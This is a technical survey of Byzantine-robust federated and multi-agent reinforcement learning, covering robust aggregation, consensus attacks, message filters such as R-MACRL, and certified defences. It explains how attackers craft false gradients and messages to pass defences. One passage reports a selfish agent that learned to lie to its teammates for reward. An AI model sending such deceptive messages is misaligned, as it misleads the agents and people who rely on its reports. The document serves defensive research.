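Both methods need a server that everyone trusts. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for this server and replaces Fan and colleagues' strict limit on the noise with a limit on its variance.

In their method, each agent acts as its own server. It sends its gradient to all the others, combines the gradients it receives with a robust rule, and updates its own copy of the policy. However, a Byzantine agent can send different gradients to different agents, as the traitors do in the generals problem, so the honest agents' copies diverge. To bring them closer, the agents exchange parameters after each update in several rounds of *averaging agreement*, a technique El-Mhamdi and colleagues had introduced. Each round at least halves the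 largest distance between the honest agents' copies and moves their average only a limited amount. Ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

The method works when fewer than one quarter of the agents are Byzantine. Every agent must be able to reach every other, so each round takes about $m^2$ messages, each the size of the full parameter vector. The Byzantine agents may change from one update to the next, but the theory assumes that they cannot alter the parameters an agent has stored. If they could, an agent that recovered from a fault would continue from a corrupted policy.

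To reach a gradient of expected squared length at most $\epsilon^2$, each agent needs a number of trajectories of order

$$\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\epsilon^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{m\,\epsilon^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{m^{1/2}\epsilon^3} + \frac{1}{m\,\epsilon^3}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the length of the gradient, whereas in Fan and colleagues' formula it limits the squared length. If the Byzantine fraction stays fixed, the first term dominates for small $\epsilon$, and adding agents does not reduce it. A single agent using the same kind of algorithm needs only order $1/\epsilon^3$, so the bound does not show that joining the group helps when high accuracy is required. If the number of Byzantine agents stays fixed, $\alpha$ falls as the group grows and every term shrinks.

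The experiments were more favourable. With three of 13 agents Byzantine, the group learned faster than a single agent and did nearly as well as an unattacked group on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. On the pole task, agents that acted randomly barely harmed even plain averaging, so surviving that attack is weak evidence of robustness. In the strongest attack, the Byzantine agents sent false gradients chosen to bring the plain average close to zero. Jordan and colleagues did not report an attack designed to defeat their own rule in these tests.

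### The geometric median for agents with different goals

Cao and Lai's *MMPG* uses the median in a setting closer to multi-agent reinforcement learning proper, in which agents share one environment. The paper is undated but cites a June 2022 preprint by Chen and colleagues, so it is no older than that. A central controller receives a policy gradient from each agent and takes their geometric median, whereas Yin and colleagues took the median of each entry separately.

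Cao and Lai proved that if fewer than half the agents are Byzantine, their method converges to a region where the gradient is small. The proof relies on the same property of the geometric median as the 2017 work on gradient descent. With two of five agents Byzantine, this property guarantees only that the median's error is at most about six times that of the honest reports.

In the simulation, five agents had to move to landmarks, and two of them sent reversed or random gradients. The ordinary method failed, while the median version earned more reward. But each agent had its own landmark and reward, and the proof treats each honest agent's gradient, multiplied by the number of agents, as an estimate of the gradient of the total reward. When agents have different goals, this estimate stays wrong no matter how many trajectories they collect.

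### How one agent can redirect a network

Agents with private rewards can also cooperate without a controller. In *consensus-based* learning, every agent sees the state of the environment and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The objective is to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent keeps estimates of this average and of the long-term value of each state. It repeatedly adjusts these estimates to fit its own reward, then averages their parameters with those of its neighbours. This averaging spreads information about every agent's reward through the network, and each agent uses its estimates to improve its policy.

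Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that an agent that skips the averaging step can make all the others train their policies to maximise its reward. Suppose two honest agents hold the value 0 and a third always sends 10. If all three values have equal weight, the honest agents move to 3.3, then 5.6, then 7.0, and approach 10. Their own rewards do not prevent this, because the learning steps shrink towards zero while the averaging weights do not. The estimates that guide every agent's policy therefore end up reflecting only the adversary's reward.

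Figura and colleagues simulated five agents on a six-by-six grid, where each agent had a target cell and lost reward for being far from it and for collisions. Without an adversary, all five agents reached their targets after 200 training episodes, but when one agent was adversarial, only that agent did. The adversary sent the same message to all its neighbours, although a Byzantine agent can send each neighbour a different one.

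### Trimming what neighbours send

The natural defence is for each agent to discard the $H$ largest and $H$ smallest of its neighbours' values for each parameter. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) analysed this trimming when agents estimate the value of a fixed policy, and found that the remaining error depends on the network and on how much the agents' rewards vary.

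*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which trimming each parameter separately fails. Three honest agents estimate their average reward in two equally likely states, 0 and 1, with the model $w_1 + w_2 s$, where $s$ is the state. A Byzantine agent always sends the parameters (5, −10). The last two rows of the table show where the estimates settle if every agent drops the largest and smallest of the four values for each parameter.

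| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents' rewards | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Honest average | 2 | −2 |
| Estimate from the false parameters | 5 | −5 |
| Trimming each parameter | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Trimming the errors | 2.5 | −2.5 |

When agents trim each parameter, the estimate for state 0 ends up higher than any honest agent's reward. The attacker pulls $w_2$ down, which makes the estimate for state 1 too low. The honest agents' learning steps correct this by raising both parameters, and the higher $w_1$ makes the estimate for state 0 too high.

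Figura and colleagues' solution, in the last row, relies on all agents having the same model. In a given state, honest agents' learning steps change the parameters in the same direction and differ only in size. The size depends on the agent's error, the difference between its reward and its estimate. Each agent therefore converts every vector it receives into a single number, the error that would explain it, and trims those numbers. The full method never discards the agent's own error. For neural networks, they use this conversion only in the last layer and trim the other layers' parameters separately. Their convergence analysis covers only linear models.

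Trimming also requires a well-connected network. A network is *$r$-robust* if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. Figura and colleagues require a $(2H+1)$-robust network. An agent may discard up to $2H$ values, so an agent with $2H+1$ neighbours outside its group always keeps at least one outside value.

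Five fully connected agents form a 3-robust network, which is enough for $H = 1$. If they split into groups of two and three, each agent in the smaller group has three neighbours outside it. Four fully connected agents are only 2-robust, because if they split into two pairs, each agent has only two neighbours outside its pair. The four-agent example above therefore does not meet the theorem's condition.

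Ordinary connectivity does not guarantee agreement when agents discard extreme values. Suppose a network has two fully connected groups of five, with each agent also linked to one partner in the other group. At least five agents must fail before the rest can become disconnected. But if one group holds the value 0 and the other 10, each agent discards its partner's value as an extreme, and the groups never agree, even without an attacker.

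On a sufficiently robust network, the honest agents' policies approach a region around a local maximum of their average reward, given the Byzantine agents' behaviour. The proof assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies eventually converge. The paper's abstract allows up to $H$ Byzantine agents in each honest agent's neighbourhood, but the formal assumption allows only $H$ in the whole network.

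### Why the exact average is out of reach

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proved that no algorithm can always compute the value of a policy under the honest agents' average reward. The problem arises even with five agents, at most one of them Byzantine. Suppose four agents behave as if their reward is 0 and the fifth as if its reward is 5. The honest agents' average reward is 1 if all five are honest, but 0 if the fifth is Byzantine and imitating an honest agent with a reward of 5. The other agents receive the same messages in both cases, so they cannot give the right answer in both.

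Like the agents in Su and Vaidya's work, these agents can only reach a weighted average. With $b$ Byzantine agents among $m$, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than $m - 2b$ of the $m - b$ honest agents. In a team of nine with two Byzantine agents, at least two of the seven honest agents may have no influence on the result. Federated reinforcement learning avoids this problem because its honest agents all have the same expected reward, so giving some of them no weight does not change the goal.

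### Exact learning when only links are faulty

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) recovers the exact optimum by assuming a weaker attacker. Despite the title, all the agents are honest, and the attacker can only alter or block messages on at most $F$ links in each round of communication. The impossibility argument does not apply because each agent has a true value, which can reach the others by another route.

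In *Q-learning*, agents estimate the long-term cost of each action in each state, assuming the best choices afterwards. Here, each agent has a private cost and pulls its estimates towards those of its neighbours. Trimming would bias the result because one agent may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour still uses the first agent's. Lee and Panagou's method instead checks each value against several copies:

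1. Each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours.
2. The neighbours pass on the estimates they received.
3. An agent accepts an estimate only if at least $3F + 1$ copies of it agree.

In the first round, $F$ faulty links can mislead at most $2F$ agents, one at each end of each link. In the second round, the links can add up to $F$ more false copies. The total is at most $3F$ false copies, which is too few for a false value to be accepted.

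The network must give each pair of agents either at least $6F + 1$ routes for these copies or none, and the pairs that have routes must together connect the whole network. With one faulty link, seven routes leave at least four correct copies, which is just enough. With only five routes, the attacker might block the value in one direction but not the other. A computer can check this condition in time proportional to $m^3$, whereas no efficient method is known for checking $r$-robustness in general. But the condition requires a dense network, and the number of values each agent passes on grows with the square of its number of neighbours.

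Lee and Panagou simulated ten robots that had to choose the lowest-cost pair for each of six tasks, with one faulty link sending values of 10,000. Their method found the best pair for all six tasks, while a method based on trimming found it for two. The network was robust enough for the trimming method's theorem to apply, but the theorem guarantees only a result near the optimum, which was not accurate enough to choose the right robots for the other four tasks.

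## Xue et al. 2021: hostile messages between cooperating agents

In federated and consensus-based reinforcement learning, Byzantine agents disrupt training. A team can also train without interference and fail later, when an attacker takes over one of its agents. The other agents' policies are fixed by then, but these agents still act on the messages they receive.

Xue and colleagues studied hostile messages between cooperating agents in a paper that first appeared in 2021 and was presented at a conference in 2022. They trained an attacker that harms a team only through its messages, and a filter that repairs those messages. They then trained the two against each other, because a filter that stops one attacker may fail against the next. Earlier papers had shown how agents learn to mislead each other and how receivers might detect this.

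### A selfish agent that learns to lie

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained six agents to cover a grid together. An agent earns a reward whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited. Each agent turns its local view into a vector and sends that vector to the agents within range, which helps the team spread out. The researchers then replaced one agent with a selfish one and trained it to maximise its own reward, while the others kept their policies.

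The table gives the average return per agent on this task and two others. In half-grid coverage, agents earn rewards on only one side of the grid. In path planning, 16 agents must reach their own goals, and no two can occupy the same cell.

| Task | Honest agents, nobody selfish | Honest agents, selfish agent silent | Honest agents, selfish agent sends messages | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sends messages |
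|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Half-grid coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return on every task and lowered the honest agents' returns. To find out what the selfish agent was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct honest agents' views from their messages. Given the selfish agent's messages, the network produced false views.

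The agent learned to mislead the others because they competed with it for a limited number of cells, although nobody had rewarded it for lying. In a version where a barrier kept it in its own part of the grid, leaving nothing to compete for, its messages did not affect any agent's performance.

The honest agents largely recovered when they continued training alongside the selfish one. On the coverage task their return rose to 60.8, while the selfish agent's fell to 32.9, less than it had earned by staying silent. However, the selfish agent could not adapt again in response, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work.

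### Checking messages against each other

The method in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) lets receivers judge messages without having seen the attacker before. It relies on nearby agents seeing related things. If two drones fly side by side and one reports a lake while the other reports a car park, at least one report is probably false.

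The filter uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability model for values that vary from place to place. From honest data, it learns how the messages of two agents depend on each other, given their relative position. When messages arrive, the receiver takes three steps:

1. It considers three explanations for each message: the sender is truthful, the message is plausible by itself but unrelated to what the neighbours see, or the message is arbitrary.
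2. It calculates the probability that the sender is truthful, given all the messages and positions.
3. It multiplies the message by that probability before adding it to the others.

Mitchell and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A *faulty* agent sends wrong messages without any goal. A *naive* attacker has learned to manipulate a team without a filter. A *cautious* attacker suspects a filter and keeps its messages within the normal range. An *omniscient* attacker has trained against the actual filter.

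In the first experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide together whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 50%. Without a filter, the omniscient attacker is the same as the naive one.

| Attacker | No filter | Gaussian process filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Faulty | 74.2 | 74.6 |
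| Naive | 50.2 | 75.2 |
| Cautious | 54.9 | 73.5 |
| Omniscient | 50.2 | 63.5 |

A simpler filter, which judged each message separately, left the team at 54.0% when the attacker had trained against it. Comparing messages with each other therefore helped, although it did not stop the best-informed attacker.

The omniscient attacker got past the filter by sending milder messages. These raised the team's loss by 34% without the filter and by 29% with it, so the filter removed little of their effect. The filter helped mainly by forcing the attacker to send less harmful messages, since a naive attacker facing no filter raised the loss by 578%.

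Mitchell and colleagues argue that no filter can catch every attacker without also harming honest teams, because a capable attacker can make its messages as close to honest ones as it needs to. They conclude that a filter should be judged by the damage done by the strongest attack that can pass it. The same is true of robust aggregation rules, which attackers defeat by keeping their gradients within the spread of honest ones.

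The filter also needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, much as the trimmed mean needs a trimming fraction. With two cautious attackers among eight agents, accuracy was 74.8% when the limit was two and 57.8% when it was one.

### A median of messages

The second experiment returned to the coverage task, with six agents. Each agent combined the messages by taking the median of every entry, as Yin and colleagues' server does with gradients, instead of adding them up. The table gives the percentage of the free area that the whole team had covered after 58 steps, when a perfect team would just have finished.

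| Method | No attacker | One selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of messages, no filter | 71.9 | 44.5 |
| Sum of messages, Gaussian process filter | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Median of messages | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| No communication | 45.9 | not tested |

The 64.9% coverage was with a selfish agent trained without the filter, and coverage fell to 56.5% when the agent was trained against it.

The median lowered an honest team's coverage to 71% of its normal level, not far above the result with no communication. Agents in different places report different things, so the median discarded most of the honest information along with the false. Coverage was slightly higher with a selfish agent only because that agent covered a lot of ground by itself.

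### Small changes to shared perception

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, attacked self-driving vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Each vehicle uses a neural network to turn a laser scan into a grid of numbers, then sends the grid to the other vehicles, which combine the grids to locate nearby objects. The vehicles do not learn policies. The attacker knows the network and calculates the most harmful change to its own message, but may change each number by at most 0.1, so the false message looks almost the same as the true one.

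The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the system finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Each cell shows the score before and after one vehicle attacks. A "graph network" is a neural network that processes the messages in several stages and combines them by the mean or the median.

| Combination method | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
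| Plain mean | 82.1 → 0.9 | 89.3 → 12.9 | 92.4 → 41.8 |
| Graph network, mean | 82.2 → 7.6 | 89.9 → 52.3 | 92.9 → 76.2 |
| Graph network, median | 82.1 → 12.8 | 87.1 → 67.7 | 90.8 → 86.3 |

Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the damage came from how the attacker chose the changes. Each additional honest vehicle weakened the attack. The median worked much better here than in the coverage task, and it lowered the score by only two or three points when nobody attacked. This is probably because the vehicles first align their grids to the same coordinates, so the median compares several estimates for the same place.

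Attackers did more harm when they planned their changes together. With three attackers among six vehicles, the score of the graph network with the mean fell to 35.1 when the attackers coordinated and to 51.6 when they did not.

The best defence was to train the network on attacked messages. With four vehicles, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one attacker and 75.3 against three. Training against three attackers raised the score against three to 88.5. This defence works if the defenders correctly anticipate the attack, and anticipating it is the main difficulty for Xue and colleagues.

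Attackers who did not know the network did much less damage. They could train a substitute network and design their attack against it, but with two vehicles this lowered the score only from 82.2 to 81.3. The substitute may encode a scene in entirely different numbers from the real network, even though both do the same job. When Tu and colleagues let the attackers eavesdrop on real messages and train the substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to 72.5.

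### What the malicious agent may do

Xue and colleagues wanted a defence that works with different communication methods and against attackers that learn. Mitchell and colleagues had already used trained attackers, and had trained the omniscient one against the filter, so Xue and colleagues are not quite fair when they write that Mitchell's method neglects attackers that can learn. However, neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Blumenkamp and Prorok repeatedly trained attacker and defender in response to each other.

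In their model, the agents share one reward, and a *communication protocol* combines their outgoing messages into what each agent receives. Besides its usual policies for actions and messages, the malicious agent has a third, private policy. This policy takes the agent's history, the messages it has received and the message $m^{\text{out}}$ it would normally send, and produces a false message $\delta$. The agent can then send a mixture of the two,

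$$m^{\text{adv}} = (1 - \omega)\, m^{\text{out}} + \omega\, \delta,$$

where $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, or simply their sum. For example, if an honest entry is 2, the false one is −6 and $\omega$ is 0.5, the agent sends −2.

The model makes three assumptions about malicious agents:

- **Byzantine failure.** The benign agents have imperfect information about who is malicious.
- **Concealment.** A malicious agent alters only its messages. It chooses its actions by the same policy as before, so that its behaviour does not give it away.
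- **No coordination.** The 2021 version allowed only one malicious agent. The later version allows more, but they do not work together.

Xue and colleagues cite Hubert Kirrmann's 2015 text on fault-tolerant computing in industrial automation for the term "Byzantine failure", rather than the work on Byzantine generals. They use the term only for the uncertainty about which agent is faulty. This is narrower than the usual sense, because the malicious agent may send false messages but must otherwise act normally.

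### Learning the attack

The attacker learns by trial and error, like the agents it attacks, but its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. In each step, a small neural network outputs the centre of a normal distribution, and the malicious agent draws its false message from that distribution. The attacker learns through *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy changes in each update.

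The attacker also receives a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the message it sends and the one it would normally have sent. This encourages messages that are hard to detect, but it is not a strict limit like the 0.1 in the vehicle experiments. The attacker can still benefit from a large change if it hurts the team enough.

A false message does harm by changing how the receiver ranks its actions. Suppose an agent estimates the long-term value of waiting as 2.6 and of advancing as 2.4, so it waits. If a false message changes these estimates to 2.3 and 2.5, the agent advances. When the task requires several agents to move together, one such mistake can waste the whole team's effort.

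Xue and colleagues describe their attack as *black-box*, meaning the attacker has no access to the parameters of the networks it attacks. But it must play many episodes with the team and observe how well the team does. Someone who hijacks a single drone in the field would rarely be able to do this, unless they could obtain a copy of the team and practise in a simulator.

### Repairing suspicious messages

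The defence is a filter inside the communication protocol, which handles messages before the agents receive them. It works in two stages:

1. A *detector* looks at all the outgoing messages and gives each one a probability of needing repair. The filter draws one message according to these probabilities.
2. A *reconstructor* replaces that message with an estimate of what the sender would have sent if it were honest. The protocol then combines it with the other messages as usual.

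Both stages are neural networks, trained so that the team earns a high reward under attack, the detector identifies the altered message, and the reconstructed message is close to the original. The last two objectives require labels that show which message the attacker altered and what it was before. Xue and colleagues have these labels during training because they run the attacker themselves, but the filter doesn't have them after deployment.

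The detector will sometimes pick an honest message by mistake. To limit the harm from these false alarms, the reconstructor also trains on honest messages, learning to leave them unchanged.

The filter is a trusted central component, like the server in Yin and colleagues' setting. It has access to every message, and the attacker cannot tamper with the filter itself. In a team of drones that communicate directly, each drone would need its own copy of the filter.

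The reconstructor also receives only the suspect message, not the other agents' messages, so it can recover the sender's information only if some of it survives in the altered message. If the attacker replaces its message with something unrelated, the reconstructor can at best produce a harmless one. Mitchell and colleagues take the opposite approach, using a filter that compares messages from different agents but does not try to repair them.

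### The arms race as a game

A filter trained against one attacker may work only against that attacker. If the attacker then trains against the filter, it can learn to send messages that get through, and the filter has to be retrained. This cycle could continue forever, because a filter retrained to stop the new attack may no longer stop the old one.

Xue and colleagues treat the problem as a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. The defender wants a high team return and the attacker a low one. Suppose there are two filters and two attackers, and the team's average return for each pair is as follows:

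| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Filter 2 | 25 | 35 |

Filter 1 stops attacker 1, and filter 2 stops attacker 2. A team that always uses filter 1 can count on a return of only 20, because the attacker can switch to attacker 2. Always using filter 2 guarantees 25. But if the team chooses at random, using filter 1 a third of the time and filter 2 otherwise, its expected return is 30 against either attacker:

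$$\tfrac13 \cdot 40 + \tfrac23 \cdot 25 = \tfrac13 \cdot 20 + \tfrac23 \cdot 35 = 30.$$

The attacker can limit the team to 30 by using each of its two policies half the time. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own mixture, so this pair of mixtures is a *Nash equilibrium*.

The full method, R-MACRL, extends such a table step by step. It adapts a technique called Policy-Space Response Oracles and repeats these steps:

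1. Train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers.
2. Add both to the pool.
3. Play each new policy against the opposing policies in the pool, and enter the average returns in the table.
4. Calculate the equilibrium of the larger table, which gives the mixtures for the next round.

Suppose a newly trained attacker 3 in the example limits the team's return to 24 with filter 1 and 27 with filter 2. The team's current mixture then has an average return of 26 against this attacker, so the earlier figure of 30 was too high. Once attacker 3 is in the table, the team must choose a new mixture and may need a new filter. The process ends when neither side can find a policy that improves on those in the pool, or after a fixed number of rounds.

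A filter from R-MACRL may still fail against an attack that training did not discover. Training stops when it finds no further improvements. This would mean that the mixture was also safe against attackers outside the pool if training always found the best possible response, but neural networks usually find only a good one.

### Results against an attacker that does not adapt

Xue and colleagues tested three existing communication methods. In CommNet, each agent receives the average of all messages from the previous step. In TarMAC, each agent receives a weighted sum of the messages, with more weight on those relevant to its own situation. In NDQ, agents learn to send only the information they need to coordinate. Each experiment was run with five random seeds.

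Xue et al. tested CommNet on a task in which predators on a grid must cooperate to catch prey. The attack lowered the team's return by 40%, and by 33% in a version with a penalty of 0.5 for failed cooperation. The filter restored the return to about its level before the attack.

TarMAC had to steer cars through junctions. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

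| Junction | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4 cars | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 4.7 | 96.4 ± 1.4 |
| Hard, 20 cars | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 88.8 ± 7.3 | 93.2 ± 8.1 |

The filter recovered about 73% of the average loss on both junctions. On the hard junction, however, the five runs do not establish that the attack did any harm, because the interval for the success rate under attack, 81.5% to 96.0%, includes the success rate without an attack. The average loss was also smaller there, possibly because one car in 20 has less influence than one in four.

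The NDQ tests used short battles in the video game StarCraft II, chosen because the units can hardly win them without communicating. In one, a few Banelings, which explode on contact, must hit a single enemy at nearly the same time, or a medical unit heals it. In the other, an Overseer must find four enemies and tell two Roaches where they are. The attack lowered the win rate in both battles, and the filter brought it back up to about 60% in the Baneling battle and 55% in the Overseer battle.

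Xue and colleagues examined the filter's effect in one Baneling battle. The malicious unit's message had changed which action the other two units ranked highest. With the repaired message, they ranked their actions in the original order. A repair does not have to be exact, because an error in a message does no harm unless it changes a unit's choice of action, whereas an error in an aggregated gradient always changes the model.

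Two further experiments tested whether the filter needs both its detector and its reconstructor. When the detector worked but a random message replaced the suspect one, the defence failed, most clearly in the Baneling battle and at the hard junction. When the reconstructor worked but the filter chose at random which message to repair, the results were unreliable, especially in the hunt with a penalty. The filter therefore needs to identify the hostile message and replace it with one the team can use.

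All these tests are favourable to the filter, because it faced the same attacker it had trained against.

### Results against an attacker that adapts

An attacker that could train against a finished filter learned to get past it. The team's return fell by about 30% in one task and 20% in another, and NDQ's win rate also dropped sharply. The filter only delayed the attacker, which needed more training than it did against an undefended team.

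R-MACRL is meant to solve this problem. The next table compares its expected returns under attack (higher is better) with those of a plain filter trained against only one attacker.

| Task | Plain filter | R-MACRL | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, hunt without penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 | 2.5% |
| CommNet, hunt with penalty | 31.91 | 35.38 | 10.9% |
| NDQ, Banelings | 11.32 | 12.36 | 9.2% |
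| NDQ, Overseer | 16.33 | 17.70 | 8.4% |
| TarMAC, hard junction | −9.80 | −9.33 | 4.8% |

R-MACRL did better on every task, including the easy junction, which suggests that training against a varied pool helps. But most of the gains are modest compared with the 20% to 30% loss that an adaptive attacker could cause against a single filter. The method also requires much more computation, because every round trains a new attacker and a new filter and plays them against the pool. With ten filters and ten attackers, there are 100 pairs to evaluate.

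Xue and colleagues also ran tests with two randomly chosen malicious agents. In the hunt without a penalty, R-MACRL (41.64 ± 1.90) and the plain filter (41.25 ± 1.21) did not clearly differ. With the penalty, R-MACRL scored 36.83 ± 1.71 and the plain filter 35.27 ± 0.66. At the junctions, R-MACRL raised the return from −0.8 to −0.7 with four cars and from −1.0 to −0.9 with 20. These junction returns are on a different scale from the table above.

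Surprisingly, the second attacker did little additional damage in the hunt. With the penalty, agents using either defence earned more reward than they had against one attacker. This may be because the attackers did not coordinate. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, coordination made several attackers considerably more harmful, so these results are weak evidence about attackers that plan their false messages together.

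The teams were also small. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) criticises earlier message attacks for choosing arbitrarily which messages to alter, or for using so few agents that the choice hardly mattered. In a larger team, an attacker that picks the most influential message may do more damage than one that controls a random agent.

### How this differs from Yin et al.

This paper has little in common with Yin and colleagues' 2018 paper apart from the term "Byzantine failure". Xue and colleagues do not cite that paper or use its mathematics.

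| | Yin and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the attack | During training | After training |
| False reports | Gradients sent to a server | Messages sent to team-mates |
| Coordination between attackers | Allowed | Excluded |
| Defence | A fixed rule, the median or trimmed mean | A trained detector and reconstructor |
| Main requirement | Honest majority with data from one distribution | Simulated attacks that resemble the real one |
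| Evidence | Proved error bounds, and tests with 10 and 40 workers | Tests with small teams, the largest junction having 20 cars |

The most important difference is that Yin and colleagues prove error bounds that hold whatever the Byzantine workers send, as long as the assumptions about the honest workers are true. Xue and colleagues prove no bound on how much reward a team can lose, and list a theoretical analysis of the game as future work. The difference is smaller in practice, because Yin and colleagues' bounds were too loose to explain their own experiments. But those bounds do show how the error scales, and no similar result is available for the message filter.

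The median and the trimmed mean work without identifying the attacker, but the message filter has to find the altered message, so an attacker can defeat it by making its own message look honest or another agent's look suspicious.

CommNet averages messages in the same way that ordinary distributed training averages gradients, so it has the same weakness, a direct mathematical connection that Xue and colleagues do not discuss. An agent can shift the average by 2 if it changes its own message by 10 in a team of five, or by 40 in a team of 20. If message size is unlimited, a single agent that knows the others' messages can set the average to any value, as Blanchard and colleagues proved for gradients.

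A median would remove this weakness, but the coverage experiment by Mitchell and colleagues shows why it is not an obvious replacement. The same problem would arise in the StarCraft battle. Only the Overseer can find the enemies, so a median of the three units' messages could discard the enemies' position even when all three are honest. If the Overseer is malicious and its message no longer contains any trace of that position, no filter can recover it from the Roaches' messages.

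## Protecting messages after 2021, from certified policies to language-model agents

Xue and colleagues trained their message filter on simulated attacks and could not guarantee that it would stop other attacks. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved a guarantee for another kind of defence. The guarantee holds for any attack that alters only a limited number of the messages that reach an agent.

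### Acting on small sets of messages

Their method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), does not try to find the false messages. It has three steps:

1. Before deployment, with no attacker present, each agent learns a policy that chooses an action from its own observations and $k$ messages picked at random.
2. After deployment, the agent applies this policy to every possible set of $k$ messages it has received. Each set yields one proposed action.
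3. The agent takes the action with the most votes. If actions are continuous quantities, such as acceleration, it takes the median of each component.

Suppose a team has nine agents, so each receives eight messages, and an attacker has altered two of them. With $k = 2$ there are 28 pairs. The six honest messages form 15 pairs, and the other 13 pairs contain at least one false message. Clean pairs are in the majority, so the median of the 28 proposals lies within the range of the clean ones. For $m$ agents and $b$ altered messages, the condition is

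$$\binom{m-1-b}{k} > \frac12\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

If the attacker alters a third message, only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean and the guarantee no longer holds. Larger sets tolerate fewer altered messages. With sets of three, two altered messages leave only 20 of the 56 sets clean. Using single messages ($k = 1$) tolerates the most, because the condition holds whenever fewer than half the messages are altered. But the policy then receives only one message at a time and cannot combine what two team-mates have seen.

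Voting needs an extra condition because clean pairs may disagree. If eight clean pairs vote for one action and seven for another, the 13 contaminated pairs can win by all voting for a third. Sun and colleagues therefore require the winning action to have more than 13 votes, so that at least one clean pair supports it. The agent can check this condition at every step but cannot guarantee that it holds.

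The guarantee is also only as good as the clean proposals. If these are to drive at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe, but if some are to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may steer the agent into it. For discrete actions, the total reward cannot fall below the lowest total the policy could earn from random sets of honest messages, but that total may be low.

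Sun and colleagues tested AME with $k = 2$ on nine agents searching for food and ten distributors managing stock. With one or two false messages, the reward was about the same as without an attack. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, AME still did better than undefended agents and agents trained against simulated attackers. Under strong attacks, both kinds of agents sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

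### Weighing each message

AME relies on honest messages overlapping, so that different pairs of messages suggest similar actions. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested AME on tasks where honest messages often do not overlap, and it did poorly even when nobody attacked. In one task, each agent knows the location of its own treasure but needs another agent to collect it. The location comes from a single sender, so a consensus of all messages tends to drop it.

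In their own method, ADMAC, the receiving agent judges each message by what it already knows. For example, a message is probably false if it places the target in a spot the agent has just searched. The agent first scores every possible action using its own observations and memory. Each message then raises or lowers these scores, and this change is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that a neural network assigns for the message's reliability. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities.

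Suppose an agent scores going east at 1 and going west at 0, so it goes west with probability 0.27. A false message adds −2 to east and +2 to west. This raises the probability of going west to 0.95 if the message has full weight, but only to 0.35 if it has a weight of 0.1.

Yu and colleagues trained the reliability network on a mix of genuine, random and deliberately harmful messages. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action that the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. An altered message can therefore count as reliable if it does no harm, and a genuine message can count as unreliable if it is misleading.

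Yu and colleagues proved that increasing a message's weight always makes the action it favours more likely. The weights therefore work as intended, but the proof gives no bound on the damage when the network misjudges a message. ADMAC had the best overall results on three tasks with five agents, under four attacks not included in its training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less robust when messages carry unique information, because the receiver then has little to check them against. ADMAC can still use such a message, whereas AME might discard it.

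### Coordination by enough agents

Some tasks don't require a whole team to agree. If two predators can catch a prey that would kill one attacking alone, it does not matter whether a third joins in. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IBGP*, call this the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem. Each honest agent starts out either willing or unwilling to act, and a solution must meet two requirements:

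- Either at least $q$ of the willing honest agents act, or none do.
- If all the honest agents are willing, at least $q$ act.

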